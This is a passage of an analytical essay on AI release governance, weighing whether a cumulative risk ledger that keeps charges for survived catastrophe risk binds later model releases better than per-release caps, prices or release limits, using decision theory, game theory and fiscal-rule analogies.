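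Thomas expects one step in the reply to remain controversial. Extinction affects how many people ever live, and some theories about how to reason about one's own place in the world imply that this changes the probability of ordinary chance events. Thomas prefers to keep the principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances, and to accept whatever it implies for someone who has no idea who they are.

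For the ten-release record, the dispute makes little difference to a developer with Beta(1, 99) beliefs. If survival were no evidence about the risk, the estimate would stay at 1% instead of falling to 0.91%. But the 26% upper limit would also disappear, which matters to anyone who thought hazards above it were plausible. The selection argument is weaker for a permanent loss of human control, because people might live through one and know it had happened.

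### Lower estimates and refunds

Even if survival justifies a lower hazard estimate for the next release, that only reduces how much of the risk budget the next release will use. It doesn't follow that the developer should get back what it has already spent.

Suppose a developer has a 10% allowance and Beta(1, 99) beliefs. The keeper charges the first release 1/100, the second 1/101, and so on to 1/109 for the tenth. The ex ante probability of catastrophe in those ten releases is 10/109, or 9.17%. If no catastrophe occurs, the conditional balance is then exactly 1/110, which is also the estimated hazard of the eleventh release, so the developer can make one more and must then stop. Learning from survival allows this extra release, because at a constant 1% hazard eleven releases would carry a 10.5% risk and the allowance would cover only ten.

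Restoring the developer's full 10% risk allowance after the tenth release would permit another twelve releases at the new, lower estimates, making 22 in all. Viewed from the start, a series of 22 releases has an 18.2% probability of catastrophe, even after accounting for what the developer would learn by surviving.

The keeper could have listed all the falling charges before the first release, since each depends only on the number of safe releases before it. The lower charge for the eleventh release is therefore already part of the original calculation, and using it to justify a refund would count the same evidence twice.

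The ex ante probability depends on what the developer knew before the series began, so the 1% charge for the first release stands even if 0.91% is now the best estimate. Revising old charges in hindsight can also remove the limit altogether. Suppose one model in a thousand is certain to cause a catastrophe soon after launch, the rest are harmless, and nobody can tell which is which beforehand. Each release then has a hazard of 0.1%. Anyone who survives ten releases knows that all ten models were harmless, so a keeper who revised the charges to match would reduce them all to zero. The charges would never be revised upward, because nobody would survive a catastrophic release to do it.

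But the developer might use what it learned from the ten harmless models to find a test that identifies the dangerous kind before launch. That would justify a much lower charge for the eleventh release without changing the first ten charges.

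## How a ledger can bind later release decisions

Someone can accept that a survived risk is over and still want it to stay in the ledger. People who expect to make poor decisions later, or who know that others will act on guesses about those decisions, may do better by limiting their options in advance. The ledger would then be a commitment device, an arrangement that makes departing from a plan later harder or less attractive.

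### Steps that pass and totals that don't

Quinn's self-torturer accepts money to turn up an electric current one setting at a time, and ends in agony even though each choice looks sensible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, once a week he can compare all the settings, from 0 to 1,000, before deciding whether to move up by one. He already knows what each setting feels like, so better information wouldn't save him. He prefers each setting to the one below it, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences form a loop, and following them one step at a time leads him to a setting he finds unacceptable.

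Quinn thought the self-torturer should pick a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that he may not need a plan. Someone who surfs the web instead of writing a memo loses nothing by surfing for one more second, but has to stop while there is still time to finish the memo. They think it is enough to stop in time, whether or not the person chose the moment beforehand.

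This reply suits the self-torturer better than it suits an AI developer, because he can look at the dial and is in pain at high settings. A developer that has made 500 releases without a catastrophe, each at a 0.1% risk, sees a world as intact as it was after five, although the chance of avoiding catastrophe through all 500 was only about 61%. Without a record, the developer cannot tell that it has passed a good time to stop.

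The self-torturer's earlier steps still hurt him, whereas a survived risk hurts nobody. *Moral Sunk Costs* describes a series in which the earlier costs are past. Someone pursues a worthy goal that they think justifies only a certain moral cost. They cause harm without making progress, then find that they can reach the goal at a further cost that is itself within the original limit. Suppose a commander thinks an objective is worth at most 100 deaths, has already caused 90 without making progress, and can now take it at a cost of 90 more. If only future deaths count, the commander should continue, which brings the total to 180. If the second attempt fails too, the same reasoning allows a third.

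The same reasoning applies to the developer's plan to stop after ten releases, because the developer will always have survived the first ten when it considers the eleventh. The exception in a rule such as "stop at 1%, unless the earlier releases turned out to be safe" applies at every review, since nobody holds a review after human extinction. The reset rule has this form. The limit can stop a release that would be acceptable on its own only if the old charges stay on the ledger after survival.

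### When the best plan stops looking best

In 1977, an economic argument was published that even a well-informed government with constant aims can do worse by choosing the best policy at each date than by following a rule. This addressed the natural objection to any binding rule, which is that a decision-maker who is free to choose can always do what the rule would have required, and can do better when the rule is wrong. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* describes this objection as a weakness in the general case for monetary rules until 1977.

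*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. Society would prefer that people not build houses there, but once they do, the government's best response is to build expensive dams and levees. If people believed the government would never build them, they would live elsewhere. But they can predict that it will, so they build houses on the flood plain and the government then protects them.

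The general version has two periods. Society's objective S depends on the government's policies, π₁ and π₂, and on people's decisions, x₁ and x₂. People make the first decision before the government sets π₂, but with π₂ in mind. If the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond, the best plan sets π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The last term is the effect that expecting π₂ has on people's first decision. By the second period that decision has been made, so a government that chooses afresh drops the term and usually picks a different policy.

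A regulator of AI releases could face the same problem. Suppose it announces a 1% allowance, but the developer expects it to approve any finished model that seems worth its risk. The developer builds an eleventh model, and by the time the regulator reviews it, the developer has spent the money and customers are waiting. If the developer had believed in the limit, it might have spent some of that money on safety instead. Halving each model's hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% would let it release twenty models within the allowance.

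This incentive depends on past charges staying on the ledger. Under the reset rule, releasing a safer model now leaves no more room for later models, because the developer gets the full allowance back either way.

The main objection to using Kydland and Prescott's result here is that it applies to a game against people who form expectations. Kydland and Prescott contrast this with "a game against nature", in which choosing the best action at each date works well. Whether a finished model causes a catastrophe does not depend on what anyone expects a regulator to do. If developers, investors and rivals would act the same way whatever they expected, the last term would be zero and the argument would not support a ledger. They probably do respond to expected leniency, but the argument is weaker the less they respond.

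A rule can also lead to worse outcomes when conditions change. Milton Friedman proposed that the money supply should grow by a fixed percentage each year, and Uneasy Money, an economics blog, notes that a less restrictive rule would allow a better outcome at any given time. Kydland and Prescott accept that governments will sometimes need to change their rules, but they want the process to be slow except in emergencies and suggest that new rules could take effect only after two years. They also favor simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. A regulator could follow both suggestions by publishing the balance and applying any increase in the allowance only to models released at least two years later. The delay would have some practical value because AI developers have revised their own commitments before.

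### Honoring sunk costs on purpose

Kydland and Prescott's policymaker has stable aims and good judgment. Many people want commitments because they expect their aims to shift or their judgment to fail. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, starts from the psychologist George Ainslie's work on temptation. People value a reward more as it gets closer, and its value can rise so steeply just before it arrives that a small early reward briefly looks better than a larger later one. Someone who wants to go to more concerts may prefer to stay home on a rainy evening, even though they wanted to go the day before and will wish the next day that they had gone.

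One remedy is to buy the tickets early, even if there will be seats at the door, because the person knows they hate wasting money and will go if they have already paid. Nozick concludes that honoring sunk costs can be useful, and that someone offered a pill to cure the habit might be wise to refuse it.

Nozick argues that a habit of honoring sunk costs can help even among rational people. Economists could object that a fully rational concertgoer would go anyway, so only a person with some other failing needs the habit. But if others know that someone will stick to a project under threat, they have less reason to make the threat. Developers would similarly have less reason to lobby for forgiveness if the regulator were known never to forgive a charge.

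In a note, Nozick reports a harder question from the philosopher Susan Hurley, who asked whether people can expect to honor a sunk cost later if they incurred it only to make themselves honor it. This is less of a problem for a developer, because it made its first ten releases for their benefits.

But the argument is hard to transfer from a concert ticket to a ledger, because sunk costs usually push people to carry on. The ten survived risks were not an investment in stopping, whereas the developer has already paid to train the eleventh model by the time it is ready, so a habit of honoring sunk costs would favor releasing it.

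The keeper can invest effort in the rule itself. According to Nozick, the more effort people have put into keeping a principle, the more they lose by breaking it, because someone who breaks it after so much effort has little hope of keeping a replacement. A keeper who has turned away several attractive models over ten years has built up that kind of stake in the ledger. Approving ten releases in a row doesn't build it, so that keeper's commitment will face its first real test at the eleventh release.

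Nozick's account of why people draw lines is more useful to whoever keeps the ledger. Adopting a principle makes one act stand for all similar acts, so a person who breaks it once has reason to expect that they will break it every time. Some lines guard against bad arguments as well as temptation. A person may foresee that "the reasoning of the moment" will later show no special reason to stop, and so decide to stop earlier, at a line that is easy to see. If the eleventh release adds the same 0.1% as the tenth, and so does every release after it, a developer that waits for a release that is obviously harder to justify may never stop. A 1% limit is arbitrary, but everyone can tell when the total passes it.

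Nozick also points out that the most accurate principle may be too subtle for other people to check. Auditors follow established rules even where other methods would reveal more, because investors can verify that they did. Outsiders can check a ledger's addition just as easily, though the hazard estimates that go into it are harder to check.

### Declining to reopen the question

The philosopher Richard Holton gives a different account of commitment in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, where he defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later. One of his examples is a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to quit soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. She can reasonably enjoy a cigarette this morning if she has resolved to quit next week, but not if she has resolved to quit today. The resolution seems to have created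 a reason out of nothing, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

Holton avoids this by separating reconsidering a resolution from revising it. The resolution gives the smoker a strong reason not to reopen the question when she feels the desire she foresaw. If she reopens it anyway, her earlier decision is only one consideration among many and may well be outweighed. On his account, declining to reopen the question is rational if people with this habit generally do better at reaching their long-term goals. The habit has exceptions, such as when someone who resolved for a trivial reason to go without water for two days becomes desperately thirsty.

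A keeper who takes this view can concede that the eleventh release might pass a fresh assessment and still decline to assess it, because its risk exceeds the remaining balance. Holton's account suits the ledger well because the keeper can leave the forward-looking calculation unchallenged and dispute only whether anyone should be doing it at that moment.

Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects to a later version of Holton's view, in which a resolution combines an intention to act with an intention not to reconsider. When a person is tempted, there seem to be good reasons to give in. If they can sensibly give in only by first reopening the resolution, there will seem to be equally good reasons to reopen it. So whatever makes the eleventh release attractive will make a review of the ledger just as attractive. Liberman proposes pairing the original intention with a desire not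 to reconsider instead, but *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) argues that this version has the same problem.

An organization, unlike a person, can give somebody else the power to reopen the question. If only a legislature can raise the allowance, an official who finds the eleventh model irresistible still can't approve it. The developer can lobby the legislature, so the separation isn't complete, but it has to persuade a second group who don't stand to gain from the launch. Holton thinks a person has to rely on habit, since someone deciding whether to reconsider has already begun reconsidering. A regulator can instead have a rule about which applications it accepts.

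Hedden thinks that past intentions have no authority over a later self, but he still sees a reason to leave some decisions alone. Liberman quotes his view that people who usually form sensible intentions, and who know that temptation often leads them to reconsider, should not reopen a question without strong evidence that the case is different. Their earlier decision is then evidence about what is best. Someone with a purely forward-looking view can keep a ledger for the same reason, provided that later reviews are less reliable than the original plan.

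### A ledger with biased estimates

Reviews can be unreliable because assessors underestimate every hazard. Suppose they put each model's hazard at 0.1% when it is really 0.3%. A developer with a 1% allowance stops after ten releases, believing the total risk was just under 1%. The true figure is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%. Under a per-release test that approves any model with an estimated hazard of 0.1%, the developer could keep releasing models after the tenth.

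| Rule and number of releases | Total risk on the estimates | True total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% ledger, 10 releases | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Per-release test, 100 releases | 9.5% | 26% |
| Per-release test, 1,000 releases | 63% | 95% |

A ledger limits the damage from misjudged hazards by limiting how often anyone can make the mistake. The person keeping it misjudges each release as badly as the person applying the test, and no individual model is safer under the ledger. But if true hazards are never more than m times the estimates, a ledger with an allowance R keeps the true total within mR, however the developer divides the allowance among releases. This holds only if charges stay on the ledger after the risk is survived, because the reset rule puts no limit on the number of releases.

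A good safety record would do little to reveal the error. The chance of surviving ten releases is 99.0% if the estimates are right and 97.0% if the true hazards are three times as high, so ten safe releases favor the estimates by only 1.02 to 1. The developer could repeat the mistake for decades without noticing it.

Whether the ledger's limit of ten releases is worthwhile depends on how much benefit each release brings. Suppose the future is worth 1,000 and each model brings a benefit of 1.1, which the world uses up before the next release. If the estimated hazard of 0.1% per release is correct, a hundred releases gain about 9.4 in expected value and ten gain about 1, so stopping at ten forgoes 8.4. If the hazard is 0.3%, a hundred releases lose about 165 and ten lose about 19, so stopping at ten saves 146. The limit is the better choice if there is more than about a 5.5% chance that the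 hazard is three times the estimate. But if each model were worth 5, every release would be a gain even at the higher hazard, and stopping at ten would be a mistake.

The bound also optimistically assumes that the error stays the same as the balance runs down. A developer with 0.05% left has a strong motive to find that its next model carries a 0.025% risk. If its estimates always come to half the remaining balance, the charges will never use up the allowance, and it can keep releasing models that each have a true hazard of 0.3%. A ledger therefore needs assessors who don't depend on the next approval, especially when the balance is low.

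### Arguing until someone agrees

Reviews can also go wrong at random, and a developer can exploit this by applying again. Suppose a model is far too dangerous to release, but each review has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten reviews it is 89%.

An ordinary ledger doesn't prevent a developer from resubmitting a model until a reviewer wrongly approves it. Neither the subtraction rule nor the conditional rule counts a failed application against the balance, and a reviewer who wrongly puts the hazard at 0.1% will find that the model fits any balance of 0.1% or more. The ledger's keeper needs to record reviews as well as releases. If the first decision stands until the developer changes the model, the chance of a wrongful approval stays at 20%. Another possible rule is to approve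 a model only when most of its reviews so far have been favorable. The chance of a wrongful approval is then 24% within five attempts and never exceeds 25%, however many times the developer applies.

The 67% figure would be too high if reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. If every reviewer would approve the same one in five dangerous models and reject the rest, applying again would not improve the developer's chances. The figure would be too low if the developer learned from each rejection how to present the model better.

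Permanent charges do help the keeper refuse a different request, in which a developer that has used up its allowance asks to have it restored because its earlier releases turned out to be safe. If the keeper considers each request afresh and has a 20% chance of granting it, the chance that at least one of five requests succeeds is 67%. Under the subtraction rule or the conditional rule, survival is not a ground for a refund, so the keeper can refuse without weighing the argument. The developer could still ask for credit under the conditional rule after shutting down a model, but the keeper can check whether the shutdown removed the danger.

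### Records that matter because others act on them

A record of the past can change what people do even when it doesn't affect what they stand to gain or lose from their next choice. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of two firms that bid against each other many times. In each round, they earn 3 each if both bid high and 1 each if both bid low. If only one bids low, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If they played only one round, each firm would earn more by bidding low, whatever the other did.

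Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that each firm bids high until its rival bids low, then bids low from then on. Continuing to bid high is worth 3/(1 − δ). Undercutting the rival is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so bidding high is at least as good when δ is one half or more. A past low bid matters because the other firm responds to it, even though it doesn't change the payoffs in any later round.

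Rival AI developers could each agree to stay within a risk allowance as long as the others do, and to publish the charges in their ledgers. A risk survived three years ago does not affect how dangerous the next model is, but it helps determine whether releasing that model breaks the agreement. If the others would retaliate against a breach, even a developer that considers only future consequences has a reason to care about its old charges. If the agreement erased charges for survived risk, earlier releases would stop counting toward the allowance, and the agreement could not limit the total risk a developer took over time.

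A developer that punished its rival by making extra releases would add to a danger that threatens everyone, itself included, so the rival might not believe the threat. Withdrawing from a joint venture or refusing a license for another product would be more credible penalties. The timing of the penalty also matters. *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses the chainstore paradox, in which repeating a game a known number of times makes no difference. Nobody can punish a player after the last round, so the player has no reason to cooperate in it, and the same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. If a ledger allows ten releases, everyone knows which one is the last, so the parties need dealings that continue after the allowance has run out.

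Short memories can also defeat such arrangements. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, give the example of a chain store that faces a series of competitors, each of whom knows only what happened in the previous round. If competitors stayed out only when the store had fought the last entrant, the store would fight every entrant, whatever had happened before. Knowing this, a competitor would stay out even if the store had just tolerated someone else, so the threat to enter after a show of weakness is not credible. Some equilibria that rely on random choices remain, but small private variations in the players' payoffs eliminate those too.

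Bhaskar and colleagues prove that in games where players move one at a time and all but at most one have limited memories, the only equilibria that survive small private variations in payoffs are those in which players ignore any history that doesn't affect future payoffs. A long-lived developer dealing with a series of short-serving officials is in much the same position if each official knows only about recent decisions. A permanent public ledger could change this by letting every new official see the full list of charges, as long as they trust the old entries. Limited memory matters less in ordinary repeated games, where Carmona and Sabourian (2011) show that players can still sustain a wide range of outcomes.

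In some of those outcomes, nobody cooperates. Both firms in the bidding game could bid low forever, and rival developers could likewise all ignore one another's ledgers. The theory shows that past charges can matter if the parties treat them as mattering, but not that the parties will do so.

The commitment argument does not require the record to be about risk, either. Developers could monitor the number of releases instead. In the biased-review example, a cap of ten releases would have limited the true risk to the same 3%. The argument therefore does not support the idea that survived risk matters in itself. If a keeper could be sure that every later review would be accurate, and that nobody would act differently in the hope of a refund or in response to a breach, the argument would give no reason to keep the old charges.

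## Whether simpler rules bind as well as a ledger

A commitment works only if the people it binds can't rewrite its terms whenever a new model is ready, but those terms don't have to depend on past risk. A regulator could instead set a maximum risk for each release, a price for each unit of risk, or a maximum number of releases, and refuse to change any of these rules as firmly as it would refuse to erase past risk from a ledger.

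### Four rules for the same series

Suppose the regulator wants to keep total risk within 1%, and a typical new model has a hazard of 0.1%.

Under a 0.1% cap on each release, the developer can argue about a model's hazard but gains nothing by citing its safe record, because the decision doesn't depend on that record. Like any per-release test, the cap doesn't limit total risk, even if it is never relaxed. A monthly cap doesn't limit the total either, unless the danger ends at a known time. In a three-company example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, roughly 1% existential risk per company per month comes to about 40% by the end of the dangerous period.

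Under a fixed price, the developer pays for each release in proportion to its hazard, and pays before launch because nobody could collect after a catastrophe. If the future is worth 1,000, charging 1 for a 0.1% hazard almost reproduces the forward-looking release test. A more cautious regulator might charge 5. Surviving ten releases doesn't justify a discount on the eleventh, because the price never depended on the first ten. A fixed price therefore commits the regulator without requiring anyone to track past risk.

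A price on risk doesn't commit the regulator to a total, however. Pizer's paper on climate policy, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, explains that a tax fixes the marginal cost of complying and leaves the level of compliance uncertain, while a quota does the reverse. The total risk is 0.4% if four future models are worth more than the price of 5, and 18% if 200 are. The mission planner of Schmid and colleagues could find a price that met its limit because the designers had a model of the whole mission, but no regulator has a list of future AI models and their benefits. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add that taxes on AI's social harm don't achieve the best outcome when people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect.

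A limit of ten releases is easier to check than a ledger, though a developer can dispute whether an update or an internal launch counts. Total risk still depends on the risk of each release. Ten releases at 1% each carry a 9.6% total risk, and ten at 5% each carry 40%. The limit also gives the developer a reason to combine improvements into a few large launches, which may be more dangerous. It usefully bounds total risk only if the regulator also caps the risk of each release. With a cap of 0.1% per release, ten releases carry a total risk of at most 0.9955%, the same as the original ten-release plan.

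| Rule | Fixed in advance | What a developer can still dispute | Total risk allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per release | 0.1% for each release | The model's hazard; what counts as one release | Open: 9.5% after 100 releases |
| Price | 5 for each 0.1% of hazard | The model's hazard; the price | Open: depends on how many models are worth the price |
| Limit on releases | Ten releases | What counts as a release; the limit | Open: 9.6% if each carries 1% |
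| Limit and cap together | Ten releases of at most 0.1% | All of the above except the price | 0.9955% |
| Ledger | A 1% allowance | Each model's hazard; the allowance | 1%, if the estimates are right |

### What counting risk adds

A limit of ten releases, with a cap on the hazard of each, binds the developer as tightly as the ledger does, but the ledger makes better use of the same total. A model with a hazard of 0.01% uses up one of the ten releases under the limit, but only a hundredth of a 1% allowance under the ledger. Under the limit, the developer also gains no extra releases by making a model safer once it is below the cap.

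The limit on releases does depend on past releases. A developer could ask for its ten releases not to count because nothing went wrong, and if the regulator agreed, there would be no limit left. But it is possible to bound total risk without any record of the past. *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes a world that faces a 1% existential risk this century, 0.9% in the next, 0.81% in the one after, and so on. As quoted in *What is existential security*, Ord calculates that this world has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

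A regulator could allow one release a year, with a cap of 0.1% in the first year that falls by a tenth every year. The caps never add up to more than 1%, however long the series runs. In the eleventh year the cap is about 0.035%, and an official can calculate that from the year alone.

So a developer can commit to a limit on total risk without counting the risk it has survived, but the total stays bounded only if survival never restarts the terms. Ord calls humanity's risk budget a "non-renewable resource", and the falling cap treats it as one by deducting each year's share in advance. This rule is simpler than a ledger, but it wastes any share the developer doesn't use. If the developer releases nothing for five years, it loses about 0.41 percentage points of the 1%, which a ledger would have kept for later.

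### What a ledger costs

The ledger's most obvious drawback is that it can block a valuable late release. Once ten releases at 0.1% have used up nearly all of the allowance, the keeper must refuse even a model ten times safer than the others. The best remedy is to hold some of the allowance in reserve. If giving up an early release loses about 0.1 in expected value and a much better late model would gain about 4, as in the earlier example, the reserve is worthwhile when the chance that such a model appears is above about 2.5%. The keeper could also count each model's effect on total risk against the allowance, so that a model that helped defenders contain older ones might restore some of it. Neither measure removes the problem, since a reserve can also run out.

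Developers who share an allowance have a reason to race to use it. Suppose two developers share a balance of 0.1%, and each has a model with that hazard ready now. Each could halve the hazard by waiting a year, but both try to release at once because a developer that waits will probably find that its rival has used up the balance. Developers already have strong reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each bear only part of the danger they add but improve their own chance of commercial leadership by arriving early. In its illustrative scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

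Separate accounts remove the extra reason to hurry. If each developer has its own 0.05% allowance, neither can release the current model, and both can release the safer one a year later. The regulator then has to decide how to divide the total allowance and what to give new companies. Friedman (2025) proposes making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would give them a reason to monitor one another. That could discourage a rush under a shared account, but only for disasters after which courts still function and companies are still solvent.

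A ledger also gives developers a reason to understate every hazard. Under a 0.1% cap, a developer whose model has a hazard of 0.08% loses nothing by reporting it honestly. Under a ledger, reporting 0.04% would halve the charge and leave more of the budget for later releases. A price per unit of risk creates the same temptation. The remedy is to have someone other than the developer make the estimate. The AI Futures Project suggests giving several outside assessors the same access as employees and having the government average their estimates, using the same weights for every company. If a developer persuaded one of three equally weighted assessors to halve a 0.1% estimate, the average would fall to 0.083%, and a 1% budget would cover twelve releases instead of ten. The Project expects companies to pressure the assessors and thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that could withstand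 it. The ledger's keeper could reduce the temptation further by raising an old charge, with a penalty, if it found that the developer had hidden evidence at the time.

The hardest objection to answer is that assessors may have no good numbers to enter in a ledger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that AI developers mostly define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. An assessor applying a cap only has to judge whether a hazard is above or below one figure, but an assessor keeping a ledger has to estimate the size of every hazard, and the errors accumulate.

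Some proposals connect risk budgets to measurable quantities. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes risk tolerance as a budget that developers may "spend" on different capabilities. In its fictional example, a score of 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, triggers a required level of security, chosen to keep the risk of major economic damage below 1% a year. Experts still have to estimate how the score and the security level affect the risk.

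*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) avoids probabilities by multiplying a model's effective training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach. The scores are relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems, so a model's scores fall as the industry advances. This may work for judging today's models, but a ledger that added up such scores would count the same model for less each year.

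Rules about computing power are easier to enforce than rules about risk, but they don't guarantee a given level of risk. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if the safety research achieved nothing, because slower development keeps dangerous models in use for longer. The best, though modest, reply to the difficulty of estimating risk is that assessors can count a cautious upper estimate, and that a cap or price meant to control risk also depends on estimates. If even the upper estimates are guesses, the 1% total is too, and regulators who simply limited releases would at least be honest about that.

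### When everyone who decides has survived

Eventually the balance runs out while the developer has another model ready. The regulator, the developer and the public have all survived. If the model has a benefit of 5 and a hazard of 0.1%, a new allowance looks better than the old limit to anyone who considers only the future. Sensible, honest people could therefore agree to it.

Permanent charges do not prevent this, because the parties can leave every old entry in place and raise the allowance. Suppose that whenever a 1% allowance runs out, survivors grant another 1% with probability q. The ex ante probability of catastrophe, P, then satisfies P = 0.01 + 0.99qP, which gives

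P = 0.01/(1 − 0.99q).

If the chance of renewal is 50%, the total risk is about 2%. At a 90% chance it is 9.2%, and at 99% it is 50%. A regulator who expected a 90% chance of renewal and wanted a true total of 1% would have to limit each allowance to about 0.1%. That is enough for only a single release, so the allowance would run out at once, which would probably make renewal more likely.

The US debt limit shows how a body can repeatedly revise a cumulative ceiling it sets for itself. The limit applies to all outstanding federal debt, so old borrowing counts until the government repays it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debt Limit* (2025), Congress modified the limit 103 times between the end of the Second World War and March 2025. After a suspension, the limit returned on January 2, 2025 at $36.1 trillion, exactly the debt then outstanding. The US Treasury's *Debt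 Limit* page states that Congress "has always acted" when called upon to raise the limit.

The comparison is unfair to the ledger in one respect, because refusing to raise the debt limit could force the government to default on obligations it already has, while refusing an eleventh model only gives up that model's benefits. But part of the trouble with the debt limit is that Congress may approve spending long before it debates the borrowing, and AI developers also commit money early. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a news outlet, that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A keeper who checked the balance before a large training run as well as before release would face less pressure from money the developer had already spent.

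A ledger that nobody could change would have its own dangers, so the keeper needs a way to tell good reasons for a larger allowance from bad ones. One test is whether the reason would have justified a larger allowance before the first release, had people known it then. A discovery that AI models can cure far more diseases than expected might pass. Survival does not pass, because the original plan already took that possibility into account.

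### What outside enforcement has to supply

Someone who does not gain from the next release has to apply that test, and they need a penalty large enough to deter breaches. Suppose a developer receives the whole benefit of 5 but counts only a tenth of the world's loss. Breaking the limit is then worth about 4.9 to the developer. If the enforcer catches half of all breaches, the penalty must be at least 9.8. The enforcer must also be willing to impose it. A fine is more credible than withdrawing a popular model, because the enforcer gains from collecting the fine, while withdrawal deprives the public of something useful.

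Damage to a company's reputation could replace a fine if outsiders can see the breach and have a reason to respond. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that an AI company start by publishing its decisions, its limits and the names of those who hold each power, a step it can take without anyone's agreement. A published ledger would similarly show every increase in the allowance.

Lenders reward governments for restraint because they lose money if a government borrows too much. The International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Rules Foster Stability as Spending Pressures Grow* (2025) reports that well-designed procedures for returning to fiscal limits lowered borrowing costs in six countries by about 0.75 percentage points within a year, compared with similar economies without effective rules. An AI company's investors, by contrast, may welcome a larger risk allowance, since it gives the company another product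 to sell. The reputational penalty would have to come from customers, insurers, employees or other governments. Even with pressure from lenders, about 40% of advanced economies and nearly two-thirds of emerging markets exceed their own fiscal limits.

Fear of the catastrophe can also restrain developers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety improves at a steady rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits. Under their "pacing" strategy, the leader goes only so far beyond what is safe, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. This strategy is stable at high hazards, while constant racing is not. The firms base these choices on their current capabilities and current safety, so this restraint requires no record of survived risk.

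Joint restraint is least reliable when the hazard is low, which is when a ledger would be most useful, because a ledger adds up risks that look small one at a time. At low hazard, constant racing is stable, but lasting joint restraint from a safe starting point is not. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. An enforcer would therefore need to see models before their release.

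Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint, partly because each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole period and cannot respond to a rival's later moves. Even at the pace that is best for the labs as a group, each lab would gain by speeding up. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties or limit on speed, and Gan's model predicts it will not slow the race.

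A developer that keeps its own ledger has none of this outside support. It chooses the allowance, influences the estimates and decides whether to grant itself more, while its rivals remain free to continue. It could record every charge honestly and still have a renewal probability close to one.

### Using the record to trigger stricter review

A regulator who doubts that a hard stop would last could instead make approval harder as the running total rises. Some countries do this with public debt, according to the IMF, by applying stricter measures as it nears critical levels. Climate economists have designed similar additions to carbon taxes, because a tax alone doesn't guarantee a particular level of emissions. *Adding Quantity Certainty to a Carbon Tax* (2016) proposes writing into law a mechanism that adjusts the tax rate to keep emissions on target. Resources for the Future's *Carbon Tax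 Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* describes alternatives in which missed targets trigger new regulation, or an expert commission reviews emissions and sends proposals to Congress for an expedited vote.

An AI regulator could combine a price with a ledger in the same way. Suppose a release with a 0.1% hazard costs 1 at first, and the price doubles each time the ledger's total charges rise by another percentage point. If every model has a benefit of 5, developers stop after thirty releases, when the price reaches 8 and the total risk is about 3%. If every model has a benefit of 50, they stop after sixty, at about 5.8%. A tenfold increase in benefits only doubles the number of releases, whereas at a constant price of 1 developers would never stop in either case. An exceptional model can still go ahead, which reduces the pressure to rewrite the rule, but the regulator can no longer guarantee a maximum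 total risk.

The record could instead trigger closer scrutiny within a fixed allowance. In the earlier example of biased estimates, where each model's true hazard was 0.3% instead of 0.1%, an ordinary ledger allowed a true total of 3%. Suppose that once half the allowance is gone, the regulator brings in new assessors, who find the true figure. The developer has made five releases, and the remaining allowance covers only one more at 0.3%, so the true total is about 1.8%. The benefit depends entirely on the new assessors being more accurate than the original ones.

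The regulator needs to set these steps before the total reaches them, or the parties will renegotiate each one as it arrives. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) finds that by 2024 two-thirds of fiscal rules had escape clauses, which suspend the rule in an emergency, but only about a third of countries had mechanisms for correcting a breach. Escape clauses gave governments useful flexibility during the pandemic but damaged the rules' credibility when governments extended them beyond the initial shock. An emergency exception to an AI ledger should therefore cover one named release and expire on a set date, and the regulator should still enter the full charge.

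## How AI developers' rules treat past risk

AI developers have published rules for handling dangerous models since 2023, in documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. None of the current frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind centers on cumulative risk. Under these frameworks, companies assess either a model's capabilities and safeguards or everything they have in use on a given date. Earlier releases affect these assessments, mostly in the next model's favor.

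### One model or one date at a time

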